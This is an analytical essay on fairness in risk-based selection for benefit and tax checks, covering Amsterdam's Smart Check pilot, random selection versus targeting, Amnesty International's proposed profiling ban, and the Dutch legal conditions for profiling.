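They estimated how much equalising rates between groups would raise violent crime, using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and assuming that judges detain the riskiest 30% before trial. A single risk cut-off detains 40% of black and 18% of white defendants. Compared with that cut-off, equal detention rates would raise violent crime among released defendants by an estimated 9%, and equal false positive rates by 7%. The increase depends on how much the groups' risks differ, so these percentages are a poor guide to tax or benefits, but the same kind of loss appeared in the example of the two tax districts.

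### Why separate cut-offs may be unlawful

Suppose an agency checks citizens who score above 0.60 and foreign nationals who score above 0.70, to bring the two groups' selection rates closer together. It would then check a citizen who scores 0.65 but not a foreign national with the same score. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes this as a conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals. The citizen has a simple legal complaint, because the agency would not have selected him if he had been a foreign national. The appeal judges in The Hague applied this test, whether the person would have been selected if not for their nationality, to border checks. If the cut-offs depended on ethnic origin, the claim of direct discrimination would be even stronger.

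A good motive may not give the agency a legal defence. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that British law allows almost no justification for direct discrimination, and quotes the judge Lady Hale, who wrote that "the law admits of no defence", however benign the motives. EU law permits some positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group, but under strict conditions. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, argue that many adjustments are better understood as ways of preventing discrimination than as positive action. Their argument is most persuasive where the original scores overstate a group's risk, because the adjustment then corrects an error. It is less persuasive where the scores are accurate and the agency wants to spread the burden more evenly.

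A reweighted model that does not use nationality gives the same score to any two people with the same recorded facts. This makes it easier to defend than separate cut-offs. However, the agency used nationality to choose the weights, and a court might consider that relevant.

There can be good reasons to treat equal risks differently. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that using a single cut-off means assuming that mistakes do equal harm to everyone. A check that suspends payments does more harm to a household with no savings. But the agency could set a higher cut-off for every household without savings, whatever its nationality, or stop suspending payments.

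A single cut-off does not guarantee equal treatment either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine two groups, each with a reoffending rate of 20%. The score distinguishes risks of 10%, 20% and 40% within the first group but assigns 20% to everyone in the second. Both sets of scores are correct on average, but a cut-off of 30% selects people only from the first group. In their example, someone designs the scores this way on purpose, but a benefit agency could do it by accident if it holds detailed files on long-term claimants and almost nothing on new ones.

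### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made one of the most careful attempts to correct a model before using it. In 2019, the city started designing Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw examined the project together. MIT Technology Review's account, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes the people involved, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis.

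The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of them. At the time, more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing. It chose a kind of model that lets people trace a score to individual variables, and used 15 of them, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. An application with a score above 0.56 went to investigators, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

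The training data came from about 3,400 earlier investigations, so they had the selective labels problem. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the label left room for subjective judgment.

An advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022, the council wrote that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and that an algorithm was therefore disproportionate.

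Before the launch, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
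| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The second row suggests bias against Dutch applicants, while the others suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The city decided to equalise the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

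The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which is unusual. They had the opposite tendency, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among cases that had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to those of applicants with a Western nationality and less to the rest. It did the opposite for cases that had not deserved one. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. It also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than its existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

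But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the second row of the table had grown substantially. The model had also become more likely to wrongly flag parents compared with other applicants. The city had not tested for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting for one characteristic would not protect people with particular combinations of characteristics, such as migrant women. An earlier study at the city, described in CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, had concluded that formulas for making algorithms fairer do not always work as promised.

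In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model over about three months. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It sent more applications to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding those that warranted investigation.

The cut-off was probably too low. Errors were much more common in the training data than among real applicants, so the model overestimated everyone's risk. A higher cut-off could have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Nationality was not an input, so the weights could work only through other variables, whose links to nationality may have changed between the test data and the live applications. The reversal could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2%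 of them and 10% of the men. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to the magazine, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the figures for caseworkers come from a different, earlier set of applications.

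In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen applications, although it had found in its own test that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this also meant choosing a biased method. He has a point, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. But switching to the model would have been justified only if it was fairer or more accurate, and the pilot showed neither. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*,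 Hilde Weerts argues more generally for tackling the causes of discrimination instead of adding an optimisation step afterwards.

### Replacing scores with lots

Random selection gives every group the same selection rate without using any information about groups. In December 2025, members of the French parliament proposed making it the rule for benefit checks. *Amendement N° AS382* (Taillé-Polian, Corbière and colleagues, 2025) would have required agencies to choose cases at random unless they had information or facts that could point to fraud. It would also have barred them from considering family situation, household income or the benefits someone received. Parliament's record lists the amendment as rejected.

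The proposal would still have allowed checks based on tips, which have their own biases. It would also have stopped an agency from selecting more cases from benefits with larger overpayments, even at random. The reasons given for the proposal describe Cnaf's 2018 model and mention disability benefits, which the 2026 model no longer uses.

A working group of Cnaf's ethics committee had discussed random selection a month earlier. It noted that the Council of Europe has encouraged authorities since 2017 to abandon targeting models, or at least to justify them very rigorously, and that Cnaf would find it hard to avoid a debate on random checks. The group thought that only giving everyone the same chance of being checked would keep people's economic situation from affecting selection. It said this would mean giving up targeting and therefore the model.

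The table shows the loss for a hypothetical agency that does 10,000 checks. Suppose its model has a hit rate of 60%, and 18% of all files contain a large overpayment, as in France. Suppose also that single parents make up 16% of all files and 49% of the highest scores, as in Cnaf's figures, and that the model's hit rate is the same for them as for others.

| | All checks by score | 9,000 by score, 1,000 by lot | All checks by lot |
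|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayments found | 6,000 | 5,580 | 1,800 |
| Checks that find nothing | 4,000 | 4,420 | 8,200 |
| of these, on single parents | 1,960 | 1,874 | 1,104 |
| of these, on everyone else | 2,040 | 2,546 | 7,096 |

Replacing the model with random selection would find 70% fewer overpayments. It would spare single parents 856 unnecessary checks but add 5,056 for everyone else. Someone who thinks checks are now unjustly concentrated on single parents might accept this, especially if each check is only a short letter. The extra burden is harder to defend if checks are home visits.

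### Adding a share of checks by lot

Choosing 1,000 of the 10,000 checks at random reduces the number of overpayments found by 420, or 7% of the total. It hardly changes the burden on single parents, so a small random share does not remedy a disparity. Its main benefit is that the agency keeps learning about people the model scores low. It also gives everyone some chance of a check, which is one reason Germany's tax code requires some cases to be chosen at random.

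*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to their predicted risk. A claim with a predicted risk of 40% is then twice as likely to be picked as one with a risk of 20%.

Customs offices have a particular need to keep learning, because traders import new goods and smugglers change their methods. In *Take a Chance*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) simulated years of inspections in which each result helped to train the next version of the model. Inspecting only the most suspicious goods brought in more revenue at first, but a mixture of suspicious goods and goods the model was uncertain about eventually did better. Unlike random selection, choosing uncertain cases can concentrate checks on unusual traders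 who have done nothing wrong. In later tests with data from four countries, each country needed a different share of exploratory inspections, so no single percentage suits every agency.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, studied the same choice for American tax audits. The IRS uses one set of audits to recover money and a separate random sample, about 15,000 returns a year at the time, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. The researchers asked whether one set could do both. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, used each method to select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and repeated this with 20 subsets of the data.

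| How returns are selected | Missing tax found | Average error in the estimate of all missing tax | Typical variation between runs | Audits that find less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by lot | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% by lot, the rest by highest predicted amount | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
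| By lot, with better odds for higher predicted amounts | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The 10% random share reduced revenue by about 5%, a difference that could be due to chance, and cut the error in the estimate by more than half. The method in the last row gives every return a known chance of an audit, but a much higher chance if the model predicts a large amount of missing tax. To estimate the total, the researchers divide the amount found in each audit by the return's chance of selection. A return with a 1% chance stands for 100 returns, so if the audit finds $500, it adds $50,000 to the estimate. A return with a 50% chance and $3,000 missing adds only $6,000. The estimates are right on average, but they vary widely between runs because one unexpected result can change them a lot.

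The advantage of this method for equal treatment is that an agency can state each person's chance of a check in advance, but it does not make those chances equal. If the model overstates a group's risk, people in that group still have a higher chance of being checked.

### Random checks as a yardstick

A single random sample shows base rates and also lets an agency compare any number of selection methods, since the agency knows the outcome for everyone in the sample and can look up what each method would have found. Black and colleagues compared their models this way without ordering new audits. The insurance study mentions the lack of such samples as an obstacle to comparing methods on real data.

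The sample does not have to be very large. According to Henderson and colleagues, guidance from 2018 asked American federal agencies to estimate improper payments to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. If 18% of households have a large overpayment, about 630 random checks would be enough. Among single parents, 31% have a large overpayment, and estimating that rate as precisely would take about 900 checks on single parents alone. A random sample of all households would have to include about 5,700 to contain that many single parents. The agency could sample single parents at a higher rate and correct for this in its calculations, but it would then be doing extra checks on the people it wants to protect.

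Random checks can also miss the same things as other checks. Black and colleagues note that the IRS's random audits understate tax evasion by people with high incomes. A model trained and tested on those audits may look fair between rich and poor partly because auditors missed some of the evasion by the rich.

### When targeting increases violations

These comparisons have treated the number of violations as fixed, but how carefully people follow the rules may depend on how likely they think a check is. Nicola Persico, one of the economists behind the hit-rate test, showed in *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing* (2002) that requiring police to search different groups more equally can therefore reduce crime in some circumstances. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt used a similar argument in *Against Prediction* (2007) to defend random selection.

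In an invented example, groups A and B each have 10,000 people. The violation rate is 20% in A and 10% in B, and the agency checks 5% of each group. Raising the selection rate by one percentage point lowers the violation rate by 0.2 points in A and by 1 point in B. The agency moves 300 checks from B to A because violations are more common in A.

| | Equal selection rates | More checks on A |
|---|---|---|
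| Selection rate, A / B | 5% / 5% | 8% / 2% |
| Violation rate, A / B | 20% / 10% | 19.4% / 13% |
| Violations in total | 3,000 | 3,240 |
| Violations found | 150 | 181 |

The agency finds more violations and would probably report a success, but 240 more violations occur in total. If the two groups' responses were reversed, the same change would prevent 240 violations.

Let r be the number of percentage points by which a group's violation rate falls when its selection rate rises by one point. Moving a few checks from B to A increases total violations if r is smaller for A than for B. Economists usually express this response as an elasticity, which is the percentage fall in violations when the selection rate rises by 1%. If both groups start with the same selection rate and violations are twice as common in A, the move increases total violations only if A's elasticity is less than half of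 B's.

Supporters of targeting can reply that nobody knows whether this condition holds. A group with many violations might respond less because its members have few other ways to earn money, or more because they have more violations to give up. Without measurements, the argument shows only that targeting can backfire. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the deterrent effect of audits may vary with income, but leave it out of their analysis.

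People must also know, at least roughly, how likely a check is. Whether benefit claimants know this is as doubtful here as it was in the hit-rate test, although an accountant with many clients may notice which returns the tax office ignores. Deterrence probably also matters less where most violations are honest mistakes than where businesses evade tax.

The workplace safety study offers some indirect evidence. Targeting preventable injuries did only slightly better than targeting expected injuries, so ranking by risk was not a serious mistake there. But the study measured the effect on inspected workplaces, while the deterrence argument also depends on what happens at workplaces that no longer expect a visit.

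Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that checks that find nothing can make taxpayers less compliant afterwards, which would count against replacing an accurate model entirely with random selection. An agency could measure how checks affect later compliance by randomly choosing some districts for a higher selection rate, then comparing the violations found there and elsewhere in the next year's random sample.

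## Whether people may be selected by statistical resemblance

Even if an agency chooses a better target, trains its model on random checks and removes proxy variables, it will still check people because they resemble others who broke the rules. A French single mother who reports every change on time can be placed near the top of the risk ranking because her file looks like those of people who were overpaid. Some critics consider this unequal treatment in itself, however accurate the score.

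### Amnesty International's case for a ban

Amnesty International made a detailed case against selection by resemblance in June 2026, after surveying 133 academic publications. It defines risk profiling as any assessment of how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule. Agencies make these assessments without a concrete suspicion about the person. The definition covers trained models, written rules and an official's unrecorded judgment, and includes both past and future violations. It excludes checks based on a factual discrepancy, such as an employer reporting a different wage from the one on a tax return.

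Part of the argument is that profiles do not work. Amnesty says that agencies cannot reliably measure fraud, so they train models on honest mistakes and let software find correlations that no theory explains. It cites researchers who call this pseudoscience. In 2025, the scientific advisory board of the Dutch police reached a similar conclusion about crime and advised the force to stop developing tools that predict individual behaviour. The police leadership rejected the advice.

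This criticism is strong against anything called a fraud score, but weaker against a model that predicts overpayments or unpaid tax. In Black and colleagues' simulated tax audits, the most accurate model was nearly always right about the returns it selected. If a score does not work, that is reason enough to drop it. It is harder to say whether selection by resemblance is wrong when the score works.

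Amnesty thinks selecting people by statistical resemblance is unequal treatment, because a profile that is right about a group on average is still wrong about many of its members. They come under suspicion before they can show that they are exceptions. Amnesty cites a Dutch investigation which found that the tax office checked chronically ill people more often because it treated high healthcare costs as suspicious. Having an official review the case later does not solve this, since the unequal treatment happened when the person was selected.

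Amnesty also denies that a higher hit rate makes profiling necessary. The Dutch education ministry had defended its student grant profile on the ground that 28% to 39% of profile-based checks found misuse, compared with 3.6% to 3.8% of random ones. Amnesty replies that a method that is wrong more than six times out of ten is a failure, and that almost any targeted selection has a higher hit rate than random selection when violations are rare.

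Neither reply is convincing. Inspectors found no misuse in 96% of the random checks, and a profile unrelated to misuse would have done no better. At the ministry's rates, finding 100 cases of misuse takes about 260 to 360 profile-based checks, including 160 to 260 of students who did nothing wrong. Random selection takes about 2,700 checks to find as many cases, including 2,600 of students who did nothing wrong. This comparison assumes that inspectors looked equally hard in both kinds of check.

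Amnesty is more persuasive when it asks who is checked unnecessarily and what the agency achieves with the other checks. The profile's mistakes affected students with a migration background more. Finding more misuse also does not prove that misuse then declines. Amnesty points out that the EU Court of Justice does not accept purely budgetary reasons for unequal treatment.

Amnesty wants states to ban risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security, where the consequences can include prison, deportation or the loss of a basic income. The ban would cover trained models and written rules, even if a person makes the final decision. Agencies could still select people by lot, and Amnesty also wants simpler rules and better help for claimants. In other domains it would allow profiling with safeguards, including independent human rights assessments, public registers and a way for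 people to challenge the result. The banned uses don't include ordinary tax audits, so a benefit office might have to select by lot while the tax office kept using scores. It is unclear which rule would apply to a tax credit for low earners.

### What it means to treat someone as an individual

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A rule that makes airline pilots retire at 60 grounds some who are still fit to fly, but this does not make the rule unjust, because every rule covers some cases it does not suit. Amnesty objects that profiles are both too broad and too narrow, since they pick out innocent people and miss guilty ones. Most rules have both faults, and a lottery has them to a greater degree.

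Schauer also argued that evidence about a single person rests on generalisations. A court believes an eyewitness because people who saw something from that distance, in that light, are usually right. A caseworker trusts an employer's wage record because such records are usually correct. When they are wrong, evidence that looks individual can be worse than a profile. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, wrongly accused thousands of people because of discrepancies in their own files.

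Schauer saw a reason to exclude race even where it has some statistical relevance, because people tend to give it more weight than the evidence supports. Amnesty itself accepts that government could hardly function without generalisations. But it cites the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who points out that the US Supreme Court has refused to let accurate group statistics justify discrimination by race or sex. That is a good argument against using certain criteria, but it does not rule out risk scores altogether.

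In his 2011 article *"We Are All Different"*, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen examined the supposed right to be treated as an individual. On his account, roughly, treating someone as an individual means taking into account all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On this account, an agency can use a score and still treat people as individuals, but it fails to do so if it relies on nationality and ignores the bank statements in the file.

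By that standard, a lottery treats nobody as an individual, because it ignores everything the agency knows about them. Amnesty recommends lotteries, so its objection must rest at least partly on something else. A likely basis is the view of Deborah Hellman, an American legal philosopher, who argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans them, meaning that it treats them as having less moral worth than others. Whether a distinction demeans people depends on its social meaning, which comes from history and status, rather than on anyone's intentions. For example, seating pupils by race demeans some of them even if all the seats are equally good, while seating them by surname does not.

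Unlike selection by lot, which implies nothing about a person, a high score can imply that the agency distrusts people like them, especially if officials have long distrusted their group. Other profiles demean nobody. The Dutch tax office has said it checks homeowners' deductions more often in the year they buy the home, because first claims contain more errors. These homeowners are also selected by resemblance, but hardly any would feel insulted. Hellman's account therefore supports banning some profiles, and leaves courts and agencies to argue about which ones. It is also less useful for judging a secret score that burdens a group without anyone noticing.

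### The Dutch conditions for profiling

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights urges agencies to use profiling with great restraint, but notes that Dutch courts have repeatedly accepted the method in principle. Its current framework, *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025) by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, replaced a version from 2021 and deals with discrimination by race and nationality. These are its main conditions:

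- The agency never uses race or ethnic origin as a criterion, whatever the statistics show.
- It uses nationality only if citizenship matters to the rule itself, as with international sanctions against a country. A correlation is not enough.
- It first tests the profile without imposing penalties, and shows that it finds more violations than random checks. It also measures the effect of each criterion separately.
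- It has no reasonable alternative. A less discriminatory method counts as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or finds slightly less.
- A neutral criterion that affects an ethnic group more than others has its own substantive justification, and the benefits of the whole profile outweigh the harm.
- The agency keeps checking for unequal effects and takes complaints seriously.

Amnesty criticises the comparison with random checks as too narrow a test of whether profiling is effective, but the College voor de Rechten van de Mens treats it only as a minimum. A profile that does better than random checks can still be unjustified if the gain is small, the check is intrusive or the rule being enforced is not important enough, since preventing an attack justifies more than preventing benefit fraud.

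The student grant profile shows how hard these conditions are to meet. Distance from the parents' home has a substantive link to the rule, and the overall gain in the hit rate was large. But Algorithm Audit found no support for the other two criteria, and the checks could involve home visits. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens expects that agencies will find it very difficult to justify any profile with a substantially unequal effect on ethnic groups, so the framework may in practice come close to banning such profiles.

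The framework does not define a small gain or a substantially unequal effect in numbers, so two agencies could reach different answers from the same figures. Because it focuses on race and nationality, it would also do little for single parents in a similar position to those in France unless the profile also affected an ethnic group. Other discrimination rules might protect them.

*Principes voor profilering* (2026), by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, calls for an end to data-driven profiling, partly because several agencies may profile the same people. Case-by-case tests can miss this problem. Suppose four agencies each check 2% of most people every year, but 10% of one group. If the selections are independent, the chance of at least one check a year is about 8% for most people and 34% for the group. Each agency would consider whether its own 10% rate is proportionate,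 without considering the combined 34%.

The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme wants agencies to check either everyone or a random selection. If the government keeps profiling, the commission wants it to show that the profiling has no discriminatory effects. The cabinet plans to respond after the commission delivers its final report, according to the interior ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026).

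### Conduct and circumstances

Many people find it fairer to be checked for something they did than for their family or address. One reason is that they could have acted differently. Another is that conduct can be evidence of the violation itself. A mismatch between a claimant's declared wages and her employer's figures would not normally arise if she had declared everything, whereas a high score based on her household would be the same either way. The philosophers David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a similar test for court evidence in 2012.

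These two reasons do not always point the same way, as examples from earlier cases show.

| Fact in the file | Is it the person's conduct? | Would it probably be absent if the claim were correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages in the employer's records that the claimant did not declare | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier reports that arrived late | Yes | No |
| Number of emails sent to the city | Yes | No |
| Rented room close to the parents' home | Partly | No |
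| Twenty adults registered in a two-room flat | Partly | Often |

Late reports and emails are conduct, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular claim is correct. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens therefore treats conduct, such as how someone fills in a form, as a possible profiling criterion that has to meet the same conditions as an address. People also differ in how much choice they have, because someone who is ill or reads Dutch poorly will find it harder to report on time.

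The distinction is therefore useful mainly for identifying direct traces of a violation. An agency that acted only on such traces would treat people more as individuals, but it would need random checks or tips to find violations that leave no trace in its files, such as a cash job that neither the worker nor the employer declares.

### Officials' experience

If it is wrong for software to select people by resemblance, it is also wrong for an inspector to select cash-only restaurants because 20 years of inspections have shown that they tend to hide sales. Amnesty accepts this, and says that the same human rights problems arise whether or not profiling is automated. But its proposed ban covers data-driven and rule-based systems, so it probably doesn't cover an inspector's hunch. If an agency only switched off its model, its inspectors could still select people by resemblance. For benefit fraud,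 Amnesty closes this gap by calling for concrete evidence about the individual before any investigation.

Schauer thought that the real choice is often between written profiles and unwritten ones. Amsterdam faced that choice when it abandoned Smart Check and went back to caseworkers whose judgments it had also found to be biased. Written criteria at least leave evidence for an investigator to find, whereas an official applying the same criteria from memory would leave none. For example, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens mentions a criterion in some of the Dutch tax office's lists that combined high healthcare costs with surnames ending in "ic", which are common in south-eastern Europe.

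The College voor de Rechten van de Mens also applies its conditions to selection by officials' intuition, and adds duties to train officials, tell them not to select by ethnicity, and record data on their choices. But it cites a 2024 review of research on ethnic profiling by police, which found few methods proven to prevent it. Replacing scores with officials' experience could therefore make unequal treatment harder to detect without reducing it.

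### When the same check is a heavier burden

Answering a request for bank statements may take a salaried homeowner an evening. The same request can leave someone else unable to pay the rent if the agency suspends payments until it has an answer. People with an equal chance of being checked can therefore bear unequal burdens, whether the agency selects them by lottery or by score.

The risk needed to justify a check depends on the burden the check imposes. Let v be the value of finding an error, b the burden of a check on someone without one, and p the risk of an error. Leaving out staff costs, a check does more good than harm if pv is greater than (1 − p)b, which means p must be above b / (v + b). If finding an error is worth €900 and the burden is equivalent to €100, the risk must be above 10%. If a suspended payment raises the burden to €900, the risk must be above 50%, so two people with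 the same score can have different claims to be left alone.

The College voor de Rechten van de Mens includes the burden of a check in its balancing test, where a home visit counts for more than an unnoticed search of a register. It still regards the unnoticed search as a disadvantage, because the search raises the person's chance of a penalty. Amnesty rejects this kind of balancing when it is used to justify treating marginalised groups differently. Yet the ban Amnesty proposes singles out domains where a mistake can ruin someone's life, and that limit makes more sense if the burden matters. If selection by resemblance were always wrong, the ban would have to cover tax audits too.

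Agencies can reduce the burden of a check by continuing to pay people while it is under way and by not treating them as suspects. This answers much of the objection when someone is checked once, but less of it when several agencies select the same person year after year because of a disability or a large family, even if every check is only a polite letter.
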